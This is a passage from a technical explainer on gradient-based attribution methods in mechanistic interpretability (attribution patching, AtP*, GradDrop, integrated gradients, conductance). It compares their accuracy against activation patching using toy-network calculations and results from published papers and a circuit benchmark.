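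It makes sense that direct effects work better for edges. In the version of the toy network with a neuron $D = \text{ReLU}(a + B)$, $a$ influences $D$ both directly and through $B$. If the edge from $a$ to $D$ included both routes, it would count influence that the edges from $a$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $D$ already represent. An edge could then get a large weight even if the source had no direct effect on the target. The researchers left out these extra stop-gradients when scoring the neurons themselves, because a neuron can affect the output through any route.

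RelP's advantage was much less clear for larger components. Arora and colleagues also tried it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the task is to find circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks on Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching with ordinary gradients both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. RelP did better on a set of difficult science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on an easier set (0.15 against 0.11). The researchers reported only their best-performing variant of RelP, so the comparison may slightly favour it.

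## When does a gradient misjudge a neuron, and what corrects the error?

Freezing nonlinear factors changes the gradient by the same rules for every neuron, whether or not the ordinary gradient was inaccurate. Other corrections target particular errors. Kramár and colleagues identify two errors that make attribution patching miss important nodes. In saturation, a nonlinear function is flat at the clean input, so the gradient is close to zero even though a patch would have a large effect. In cancellation, effects along different routes nearly sum to zero, so a small error in one of them can bring the whole estimate close to zero.

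AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, has a separate correction for each of the two errors. Integrated gradients, an older technique, can correct both but introduces errors of its own.

### Saturation

An attention weight lies between 0 and 1. Once it is close to either limit, small changes to the attention score barely affect it.

The head from the earlier example attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and its output is $\sigma(n)$, where $n$ is the activation of an earlier neuron. If $n$ is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the neuron lowers the head's output from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of $-0.498$. But the slope at $n = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is $-0.015$, more than thirty times too small.

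Starting from $n = 0$ instead gives an overestimate. The slope there is 0.25, so the estimate for raising $n$ to 6 is $+1.5$, three times the true change. That would take the output to 2, but a weighted average of 1 and 0 can't exceed 1. The underestimate is more serious, because researchers would probably never patch a neuron that scored $-0.015$.

Some evidence suggests that saturation matters in real models. Kramár and colleagues ranked the attention nodes of Pythia-12B (an open model with 12 billion parameters) by their true patch effects on the Barcelona prompt and by their attribution patching scores. Many of the nodes that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys. Patching these often changed an attention weight greatly, as we would expect if the clean weight was saturated.

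MLP nonlinearities saturate too, so the estimate depends on whether we define a neuron as the input to the nonlinearity or as its output, the activation. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is $-1$ on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted prompt, so its activation goes from 0 to 2. ReLU is flat at $-1$, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero, and so is the estimate. If the gradient with respect to the activation is 0.4, the estimate using the activation is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Patching either one has the same effect on the model, but the metric is closer to linear in the activation, which is why Kramár and colleagues chose the activation as their node.

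This choice only avoids the neuron's own nonlinearity. Later neurons can still be in a flat region, like $C$ in the toy network.

### Recomputing the softmax for queries and keys

The correction for attention works in the same way: compute the first nonlinear step exactly, then use a gradient for everything after it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
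2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that the patched query would produce.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

If $A_k$ is the weight on position $k$, the corrected estimate for a query is

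$$\hat{I}(\text{query}) = \sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_k}$$

In the two-position example, the first weight falls by 0.498. The first position has a value of 1, so the gradient of the output with respect to its weight is also 1, and the corrected estimate is exact. In a real model, the corrected estimate would still have some error because it treats everything after the softmax as linear.

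Keys are harder because a single key affects the attention weights for every query at its own position or later. Recomputing all of these for each of $T$ keys would take work proportional to $T^3$. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that when the score at one position changes, the softmax keeps the weights at all other positions in the same proportions to each other.

If the patch changes the score at position $t$ by $\Delta s$, the new weight there is

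$$A_t' = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A_t}{1 - A_t} + \Delta s\right)$$

and the remaining positions share whatever is left. For example, suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a patched key lowers the first to 0.2. The other two must now add up to 0.8 and keep their 3:1 ratio, so they become 0.6 and 0.2. We don't need to run the softmax again.

Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, this correction accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement on attention nodes.

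### Neurons that change later attention

This correction does not apply to neurons, even though a neuron can affect the output by changing where a later head attends. The neuron's gradient still passes through the softmax, so its score will be too small if the head's attention is saturated. RelP doesn't solve the problem either, because it freezes the attention weights and so gives the neuron no credit for directing attention.

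Correcting the scores of queries and keys takes little compute because each belongs to one head. A neuron adds its output to the residual stream, which every later head takes as input, so fully correcting neuron scores would require recomputing the attention weights of all those heads separately for each neuron.

It should be possible to do this for a few selected heads. Suppose patching a neuron changes its activation by $\delta$ at some position. If we hold normalisation fixed and ignore the neuron's effects by way of other components, the attention score there changes by

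$$\Delta s = \delta \; x_q^\top W_{QK}\, w_u$$

where $x_q$ is the residual-stream vector at the query position, $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $w_u$ is the neuron's output vector. We can put $\Delta s$ into the formula for $A_t'$ to get the new attention weights, and then multiply their changes by the gradients as before. Kramár and colleagues define their correction only for queries and keys, so this extension is untested. A sensible way to use it would be to find important queries and keys first, then look for the neurons that affect their scores.

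A small gradient estimate can also be roughly right, because some neurons have a small effect by themselves. Suppose the score of 6 comes from twelve neurons that contribute 0.5 each, and that all of them contribute nothing on the corrupted prompt. Patching one lowers the score to 5.5 and the head's output by only 0.0016, which is reasonably close to the gradient estimate of 0.0012. Patching all twelve would lower the output by 0.498, but testing the neurons one at a time would not reveal this, whether with the gradient or with activation patching. Saturation makes the gradient badly wrong about a single neuron only when patching that neuron alone can move the score out of the function's flat region.

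### Cancellation

Consider a smaller network:

$$M = a - \text{ReLU}(a - 0.5)$$

Suppose $a$ is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. $M$ is then 0.5 on the clean run and 0 after the patch, so the true effect is $-0.5$. But at $a = 2$, the direct route has a slope of 1 and the route through the ReLU has a slope of $-1$, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

The direct estimate, $-2$, is correct. But the gradient overestimates the effect along the other route, as it did for $B$ in the toy network, giving $+2$ instead of $+1.5$. This error of a third makes the two estimates cancel, so the estimated total effect is $0$ instead of $-0.5$.

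When the direct and indirect effects cancel more closely, a much smaller error can be a problem. If the direct effect is $-2$ and the indirect effect is $+1.9$, the total is $-0.1$. Overestimating the indirect effect by 5% gives a total of $-0.005$, which is twenty times too small. Underestimating it by 5% gives $-0.195$, almost twice the true size. Cancellation can therefore make a score too small or too large, but Kramár and colleagues are mainly concerned with neurons that are missed because their scores are too small.

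Neither route in this network is flat, although the network looks saturated from outside because $M$ stays at 0.5 whenever $a$ is above 0.5. We can recover the direct route's large slope by removing the other route. That wouldn't work for the saturated attention head, where every route goes through the same flat function.

### GradDrop

GradDrop removes the routes through one layer at a time. For each of the model's $L$ layers, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and compute the attribution patching estimate again. If $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for neuron $n$ without layer $\ell$, the score for one pair of prompts is

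$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L - 1} \sum_{\ell = 1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\right|$$

Taking absolute values prevents estimates of opposite sign from cancelling again when we add them. The sum has $L$ terms, but the formula divides by $L - 1$ because the term for dropping the neuron's own layer is always zero.

Suppose the small network has two layers, with $a$ in the first and the ReLU in the second. Dropping the first layer gives an estimate of 0. Dropping the second leaves only the direct route, which gives an estimate of $-2$. The score is $(0 + 2)/1 = 2$. GradDrop detects the neuron when the ordinary gradient does not, but its score is four times the size of the true effect.

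In a deeper network, the score can also be too small. If the same two routes were part of a 40-layer model, dropping any of the 38 irrelevant layers would leave the estimate at zero. Only one of the 40 estimates would reveal the neuron, so its score would be $2/39$, or about 0.05. That is a tenth of the true size, and the same score that a neuron with an effect of 0.05 and no cancellation would get. GradDrop is therefore useful for deciding which neurons to patch, but not for estimating the size or direction of their effects.

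Kramár and colleagues also wanted to avoid creating new misses. If only $K$ of the later layers affect a neuron's estimate, dropping any other layer (apart from the neuron's own) leaves it unchanged, so

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) \ge \frac{L - K - 1}{L - 1}\,\left|\hat{I}(n)\right|$$

If five of 40 layers matter, the new score is at least 87% of the old one. It can be much larger only if there is a lot of cancellation between routes, and according to the paper, an increase of more than about three times is unlikely in general.

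A larger GradDrop score is sometimes a false positive. If later components exactly cancel a neuron's direct effect, patching the neuron shows a total effect of zero, but GradDrop still gives it a positive score. That score might be useful to a researcher looking for neurons whose effects the model compensates for. Other researchers can identify the false positive by patching the neuron.

#### The neurons it recovered

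Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. It greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. To check that cancellation had caused these misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A high ratio means that other routes undo most of the direct effect. (The neuron in the small network has a ratio of 4.)

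The three highlighted neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, the other routes offset more than nine-tenths of the direct effect, so cancellation is a convincing explanation. It is also plausible for the neuron with a ratio of 5.35. The third neuron has no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled. Two indirect routes could have cancelled each other, which GradDrop would also detect, but the ratio is not evidence of this.

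GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer. Reusing gradients can cut this computation roughly in half, since dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients after it. GradDrop is also less useful when researchers average over many pairs of prompts, because whether two routes cancel tends to depend on the particular pair. A neuron that attribution patching misses on one pair may get a high score on the next. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* when there is only one pair and ordinary attribution patching when there are many.

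### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. The method averages the gradient over steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.

We can do the same with a neuron's activation. As before, let $f(v)$ be the metric when we force the neuron to take the value $v$, and let $\Delta = n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}}$. Then

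$$\text{IG}(n) = \Delta \int_0^1 f'(n_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \Delta)\, d\alpha = f(n_{\text{corr}}) - f(n_{\text{clean}})$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change, so the result is exactly the patch effect, however curved the function is.

In the original toy network, $M = a - 0.8B + 0.5C$, and patching $a$ from 2 to 0 takes it through three regions:

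| Range of $a$ | Slope | Change in $M$ as $a$ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The average slope, weighted by the length of each region, is 0.15. Multiplying by the activation difference of $-2$ gives $-0.3$, the true effect.

The method also gives the right answers for cancellation and saturation. In the small network above, the slope is 0 as $a$ falls from 2 to 0.5, then 1 as $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0. The average slope is therefore 0.25, and multiplying it by the change in $a$, $-2$, gives $-0.5$. For the saturated head, the path leaves the flat part of the curve and crosses the steep part, so the average includes the steep slopes.

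This exactness has little practical value for a single neuron, because activation patching gives the same answer in one forward pass. Integrated gradients can save compute only by scoring many neurons together and limiting the number of steps, both of which introduce errors.

### Too few steps

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use ten. Their formula includes the gradient at the corrupted value and leaves out the one at the clean value, while the formula in Arora and colleagues does the reverse. With enough steps this makes no difference, but with only a few it can matter a lot. For the toy neuron, with a true effect of $-0.3$, the estimates are as follows (taking the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0):

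| Steps | Including the clean value | Including the corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.32 | −0.38 |
| 100 | −0.31 | −0.32 |

Five steps that include the corrupted value do worse than ordinary attribution patching, which uses a single gradient at the clean value.

The true effect of the saturated head is $-0.498$. Ten steps give $-0.42$ if we include the clean value and $-0.57$ if we include the corrupted one, both much closer than $-0.015$.

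Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, writes that an accurate estimate could take around 100,000 steps, but uses five because earlier work found that five did well in practice. The larger number seems too pessimistic. Sun describes the average as a Monte Carlo estimate, which samples points at random, but the formula uses evenly spaced points. The error is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, and in the toy network a hundred steps are enough to get within about 5%.

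### Moving many neurons together

Marks and colleagues score many nodes in parallel, as long as none depends on another. The neurons in one MLP layer meet this condition, so we can move them all from their clean to their corrupted values in the same ten steps, computing every neuron's gradient at each step.

Neurons in different layers need separate runs, because overwriting an early neuron and a later one at the same time would prevent the early one from affecting the later one. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. Ten steps for each layer of a 32-layer model would take 320 forward and backward passes, compared with two forward passes and one backward pass for attribution patching.

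However, neurons in the same layer can interact after that layer. When we change their activations together, each neuron's gradient comes from a run in which the others have changed too, so its score may differ from the effect of patching that neuron alone.

Suppose two neurons, $p$ and $q$, are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. We can compare a metric that needs both neurons, $pq$, with one that needs only either of them, $\min(p + q, 1)$:

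| Metric | True effect of patching $p$ alone | Gradient estimate for $p$ | Integrated gradients for $p$, moving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $pq$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $\min(p+q,\,1)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For both metrics, the gradient estimate of the single-neuron effect is exact, while the integrated gradients estimate is wrong. Patching both neurons changes either metric by $-1$, and integrated gradients assigns $-1/2$ to each neuron. For $pq$, this equal split matches the half rule in RelP.

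The second metric also shows an advantage of moving neurons together. The two neurons are backups for each other, so patching them one at a time would miss them, but integrated gradients finds both. The value $-0.5$ is wrong as an estimate of what happens when a single neuron changes, but it may be more useful than the correct value for finding a circuit.

Marks and colleagues tested attribution patching on sparse-autoencoder features, comparing estimated and true effects on 30 prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like". The estimates were generally accurate, but too low for some effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. We might expect a linear approximation to be less accurate there, because a change passes through more layers before reaching the output. Integrated gradients improved the estimates significantly. The test didn't include neurons, so the improvement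 may be larger or smaller for them.

### Activations or inputs?

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection between components by multiplying the change in the source's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to the target's input. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several steps, but papers differ on what changes from step to step.

According to Arora and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues (2024) introduced a version that gradually moves the model's inputs from the token vectors of one prompt towards those of the other, rerunning the whole model at each step. It then averages a component's gradients over the steps and multiplies the average by the total difference in the component's activation between the two prompts. Marks and colleagues instead move the component's own activation. Arora and colleagues call these methods IG-inputs and IG-activations.

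Sun also credits EAP-IG to Hanna and colleagues, but gives a formula that varies the component's activation, which conflicts with the other account. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark lists both versions, as "EAP-IG-inputs" and "EAP-IG-activations", so it's best to check the formula whenever a paper uses only the name "EAP-IG".

The input version needs less compute because ten steps score every component in the model, regardless of how many layers it has. However, the patch effect measures what happens when one neuron changes and the prompt stays the same, while the input version changes the entire prompt along with the neuron. Most of its gradients also come from inputs that don't correspond to real text. For example, the point halfway between the vectors for "Barcelona" and "Beijing" isn't the vector of any word.

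The neuron may also change unevenly along the path. In the toy network, suppose $a = 2x^2$, where $x$ is the input and falls from 1 to 0. Evenly spaced values of $x$ give more points where $a$ is small. Half of them have $a$ below 0.5, which is only a quarter of its range. The average gradient rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the estimate is $-0.49$ instead of $-0.3$, an error that adding more steps will not correct.

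On the benchmark, averaging more gradients didn't produce better circuits. For Llama 3.1, the average error over the five tasks was 0.08 for EAP, 0.10 for the input version and 0.16 for the activation version. The activation version did about as well as EAP on arithmetic and the Mary-and-John task, but its error on the difficult science questions was 0.37, twice EAP's.

These results don't contradict those of Marks and colleagues, because the benchmark scores whole circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, while Marks and colleagues checked the estimated effects of individual features. But a better approximation to the patch effect doesn't guarantee a better circuit, and integrated gradients isn't necessarily more accurate than a single gradient just because it takes more compute.

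### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had already extended integrated gradients to neurons in a way that avoids the problem of uneven steps. They define a neuron's conductance as the part of the integrated gradients that passes through it. If the input moves from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 along this path, then

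$$\text{Cond}(n) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\, \frac{\partial n}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The sum covers every number in the input. By the chain rule, it simplifies to

$$\text{Cond}(n) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\, \frac{dn}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

To compute this, we multiply the gradient at each step by the amount the neuron changed in that step, then add up the results. IG-inputs averages the gradients, then multiplies the average by the neuron's total change. The two methods give the same result if the neuron changes at a constant rate.

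Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence, a measure from an earlier paper. This is the average gradient along the same path, without multiplying by any change in the neuron:

$$\text{IntInf}(n) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\, d\alpha$$

The toy network with $a = 2x^2$ gives a different combination for each method. Here the path goes from the clean input to the corrupted one, so a negative score means that $M$ falls:

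| Score | What moves | What we multiply the gradient by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Nothing | Total change in $a$ | −0.40 |
| IG-activations | $a$ | Total change in $a$ | −0.30 |
| IG-inputs | $x$ | Total change in $a$ | −0.49 |
| Conductance | $x$ | Change in $a$ at each step | −0.30 |
| Internal influence | $x$ | Nothing | 0.25 |

Internal influence is positive because raising $a$ raises $M$ on average, but the patch *lowers* $a$. Dhamdhere and colleagues make the general objection that a neuron can have a positive internal influence even when the change in its activation reduced the output. The objection is fair if we want to know what the neuron contributed, but an average slope can still be useful for predicting the effect of small changes.

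Conductance gives the exact patch effect here only because the input affects $M$ through $a$ alone. If other neurons change, conductance splits their joint effect among them, as integrated gradients does when we move several neurons together. In the networks that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, the conductances of a layer add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input. The conductances of the neurons in one MLP layer of a transformer don't add up to this difference by themselves, because the residual stream also carries information past those neurons.

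Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that doubles its input and then limits the result to 1. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the doubled value is 2, where the gradient is zero, but its conductance is 1, the full change in the output. (The paper prints "max" in the formula for this network, although the explanation requires "min".)

Arora and colleagues say conductance is arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and they regret that recent benchmarks omit it.

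### The 2018 ablation study

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested these measures on Inception, an image classifier. They scored filters instead of single neurons. A filter is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. The layers they studied had 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted label's score fell. They did the same for the other measures.

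| Measure | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this comparison artificially favours gradient times activation. Ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so they expected ablation and gradient times activation to agree. In their view, the test shows that conductance and gradient times activation both outperform the two weaker measures, but not whether conductance is better than gradient times activation.

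Whether this is a bias depends on what we want to measure. Gradient times activation is meant to estimate the effect of setting a unit to zero, so it should correlate highly with that effect. Conductance measures a unit's share of the difference between a blank image and the actual image, so we have less reason to expect it to match the effect of ablating a single unit. Gradient times activation, the simplest measure, was the most accurate at predicting the effects of interventions on individual units in this network.

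The correlations may also cover different filters, since "repeating the process" could mean choosing the ten highest-scoring filters by each of the four measures. A result for image filters also may not apply to neurons in a transformer, where attention and the residual stream provide many more routes to the output.

Conductance did better in tests with several filters. On average, ablating 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance was enough to change the predicted label, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for just 5 images. The paper gives no equivalent figure for gradient times activation.

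In another experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to select filters important for a class of images, such as a type of boat, and trained a small classifier on those filters alone. Averaged over four sets of classes, classifiers trained on five filters were 69% accurate when the filters were selected using conductance and 57% accurate when they were selected using gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the gap shrank to 88% against 84%. This test measures how well the filters predict the class, not what would happen if we changed them.

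## How closely do gradient scores agree with activation patching?

Researchers measure how closely gradient scores agree with activation patching in four main ways. They correlate the scores with the true patch effects, compare how the two methods rank neurons, count the patches needed to find the neurons with the largest effects, or build a circuit from the highest-scoring neurons and test its faithfulness. A gradient method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

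Suppose we know the size of the true patch effect for six neurons, and two imperfect methods estimate it:

| Neuron | True effect | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| S | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| T | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| U | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Method X is exact except for Q, which it misses completely. A gradient can miss an effect this way when effects along different routes cancel. Method Y estimates the two large effects at half their size and ranks the four small ones in reverse order.

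| Standard | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.997 |
| Rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Patches needed to find P and Q, in order of score | 6 | 2 |

Rank correlation can't distinguish the two methods because errors on minor and important neurons count equally. Pearson correlation depends mainly on the largest effects but ignores scale, so Method Y scores almost perfectly even though its estimates for the two important neurons are off by a factor of two.

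Faithfulness is a property of a set of neurons, but activation patching scores neurons one at a time. If each of two neurons can compensate for the loss of the other, patching either one alone has no effect, so a method that agreed perfectly with activation patching would give both a score of zero. A circuit selected by those scores would leave out both neurons and be unfaithful.

### The cost of finding the largest effects

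Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching and AtP* with several methods that use no gradients. Each method first estimated the effect of every node. The researchers then patched nodes one at a time, highest estimate first, until they had patched the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. They scored each method by the total compute for both stages, counted in forward passes, which they call the cost of verified recall. A method that ranked the nodes in order of true effect would need only $K$ patches.

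For example, suppose the estimates take as much compute as four forward passes, and they rank the five most influential neurons 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 900th. If the neuron in 900th place has the smallest true effect of the five, finding the top four takes 9 passes and finding all five takes 904. One badly ranked neuron can therefore account for most of the total, so the researchers also report the number of passes needed to find 90% of the top nodes.

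They ran these tests on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They ranked neurons separately from attention nodes, which were each head's query, key, value and output. Measuring the cost requires the true effect of every node, so they had to patch all of them anyway, and this expense limited them to a few sets of prompts:

| Prompts | What changes in the corrupted version |
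|---|---|
| The Barcelona prompt | Barcelona becomes Beijing |
| Michael and Jessica go to a bar, and Michael gives a drink to... | Ashley gives the drink, so the next word is "Michael" |
| A random fragment of text about a festival | An unrelated fragment about rules |
| 120 pairs like the Michael and Jessica one, using six names | The names |
| Prompts that call for "a" or "an" | The correct article |

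The competing methods save compute by patching several nodes at once. They assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of the separate effects.

One of them divides the nodes into fixed blocks, patches each block all at once, and then searches the blocks with the largest effects. With a million neurons in blocks of 1,000, patching the blocks takes 1,000 passes. If the important neurons lie in 20 blocks, searching those takes another 20,000, far fewer than the million needed to patch every neuron separately. A hierarchical version groups the blocks into larger blocks. Either version could overlook a block in which one neuron's effect of $+0.5$ cancels another's effect of $-0.5$.

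Another method, subsampling, patches random subsets. In each run, it includes every node independently with some probability $p$. The estimate for node $n$ is the average effect in the runs that patched it, minus the average effect in the runs that didn't:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{SS}}(n) = \bar{I}_{\text{with } n} - \bar{I}_{\text{without } n}$$

The other nodes appear equally often in both groups of runs, so their contributions cancel on average if effects are additive. Every run provides evidence about every node, but the other nodes in each subset add noise.

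Attribution patching found the most influential nodes with less compute than any of these methods, and AtP* improved on it further. AtP* missed only a small minority of the top nodes, as shown by the compute needed to find 90% of them. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the random pair of text fragments. Kramár and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the method doesn't need a closely matched corrupted prompt or a behaviour with a tidy circuit.

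AtP* was not always the most efficient version. GradDrop requires extra backward passes before any patching starts, and these take up a large share of the compute needed to find the top ten nodes but a small share of that needed to find the top thousand. AtP* scored worse than attribution patching with only the query-key correction on a summary measure that gives each order of magnitude of $K$ about the same weight.

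When Kramár and colleagues used many prompt pairs, the gradient scores and the true effects measured slightly different things. The gradient score averages the absolute values of a node's estimated effects, but they define the node's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. A neuron whose effect changes sign between pairs could therefore count as a false positive and require an extra patch on each pair, even if the gradient estimated its effect correctly every time.

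These experiments show that gradients work well for choosing what to patch first, but not that the estimates can replace patching, because the paper doesn't compare the sizes of the estimates with the true effects or count false positives. The results also come from one family of models, all much smaller than current frontier models.

### Screening by gradient and verifying by patching

In practice, researchers use gradients to score all the neurons and patch only those with the highest scores. Patching exposes the false positives, but it doesn't reveal influential neurons that scored too low to be patched. Kramár and colleagues knew when they had found the top $K$ nodes in their experiments, but a researcher studying a new behaviour doesn't know whether any are missing.

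They propose using subsampling to put an upper limit on what the screening missed. The procedure is:

1. Patch the $K$ nodes with the highest gradient scores individually.
2. Patch many random subsets of nodes, and calculate the subsampling estimate for every node outside the top $K$.
3. For each of these nodes, find the smallest effect that the data rule out at a chosen confidence level.
4. Take the largest of these limits as the limit for all the remaining nodes.

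The third step is a one-sided statistical test. If $d_n$ is the subsampling estimate for node $n$ and $s_n$ is its standard error, the test statistic for an effect of size $\theta$ is

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |d_n|}{s_n}$$

A large $t_n$ is evidence that the true effect is smaller than $\theta$. Suppose $d_n$ is 0.02 and $s_n$ is 0.01. With many runs, 99% confidence requires a $t_n$ of about 2.33, so we can rule out effects larger than $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.01 = 0.043$. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and, if $d_n$ stayed the same, lower the limit to 0.032.

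This procedure doesn't need the stricter threshold usually required when testing thousands of nodes, where some will pass by chance. It concludes that no remaining node has an effect of $\theta$ or more only if the data rule out such an effect for every node. If one node did have such an effect, its own test would wrongly rule it out at most 1% of the time. The limit still tends to get looser as the number of nodes grows, because it depends on the node with the worst combination of a large estimate and a large error.

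Kramár and colleagues tried this diagnostic on nodes outside the top 1,024 chosen by AtP*. On a single prompt pair, AtP* had missed a node with a substantial effect, and the limit settled near that node's true effect fairly early. On a distribution of prompts where AtP* had missed no node with a large effect, the limit kept falling as they added runs. For a distribution, the diagnostic takes much less compute than patching the top 1,024 nodes, because each random subset can use a different prompt pair, whereas patching those nodes takes 1,024 passes for every pair.

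The guarantee depends on effects roughly adding up. If two neurons back each other up, patching either alone might have no effect, while patching both lowers the metric by 1. Among the runs that patch the first neuron, a fraction $p$ also patch the second, so the estimate for the first is $-p$ instead of zero. Making $p$ smaller reduces this bias, but then fewer runs include any given neuron and the estimates become noisier. Kramár and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model of interactions. The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed, which tended to be true when they checked.

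The limit applies to each missed neuron separately. Even if we can rule out effects larger than 0.04, a thousand missed neurons with effects of 0.01 each could still add up to 10. If a behaviour depends on many small contributions, the list could pass this diagnostic while missing most of the neurons involved.

### Circuits as the test

Researchers looking for a circuit care less about each neuron's separate effect than about whether the highest-scoring neurons work together. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gave early evidence that gradients could help, using edge attribution patching to score the connections between components. According to Kramár and colleagues, the results agreed with circuits that researchers had previously worked out by hand. The "Automated Circuit Discovery" in the title is an earlier algorithm that searches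 for circuits by intervening on the model.

Agreement with a circuit found by hand is an uncertain standard because the circuit may be incomplete. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead tests whether a proposed circuit works. It keeps the highest-scoring components running and gives all the others their values from the corrupted input. It then measures the logit difference and rescales it to give the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 for the full model and 0 for a fully corrupted run. The benchmark plots faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and calculates the area under the curve, called CPR, where higher is better. The scores discussed earlier from the same benchmark measured the distance from a faithfulness of 1, so exceeding the full model's logit difference made a circuit's score worse, whereas it raises CPR.

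CPR also depends little on small circuits, since circuits with up to 1% of the components contribute less than 1% of the area. A random ranking still scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the components to all of them.

### Matryoshka attribution

The current leader on the benchmark learns its scores by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, report that their method, MAttr, averages 5.6 on the official leaderboard for circuits made of connections. The runner-up averages 1.95. (The paper shares its first author with the study that found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.)

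MAttr gives every component a score of zero to begin with, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a circuit size $k$ at random.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, using $\alpha_n = \sigma(s_n + c_k)$, where $s_n$ is the component's score and $c_k$ is whatever constant gives the right total.
3. Run the model, setting each component to $\alpha_n$ times the value it computes in that run plus $(1 - \alpha_n)$ times its value on the corrupted input.
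4. Backpropagate from the metric to the scores and adjust them to improve the result.

Raising $k$ raises every component's weight, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Training on all sizes produces one ranking that has to work for each size.

The method starts out very close to integrated gradients. Let $g_n(t)$ be the gradient for component $n$ times its activation difference (clean minus corrupted here), when every component has a weight of $t$. Arora and colleagues prove that if the aim is to raise the logit difference by ordinary gradient descent, the first update to the scores is on average proportional to

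$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\big(g_n(t) - \bar{g}(t)\big)\,dt$$

apart from an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. Here $\bar{g}(t)$ is the average of $g_n(t)$ over all components. The expression is a weighted form of integrated gradients, with the average subtracted. Later updates differ because the scores learned so far determine which components keep most of their clean computation. A neuron can then earn credit for what it adds to a partly built circuit.

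### Scores for heads and MLP blocks

Arora and colleagues also tested older methods on circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. These are CPR scores from the benchmark's validation set, averaged over 12 combinations of model and task:

| Method | CPR |
|---|---|
| MAttr | 2.06 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| Activation patching, noising | 1.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Gradient × activation difference | 0.46 |
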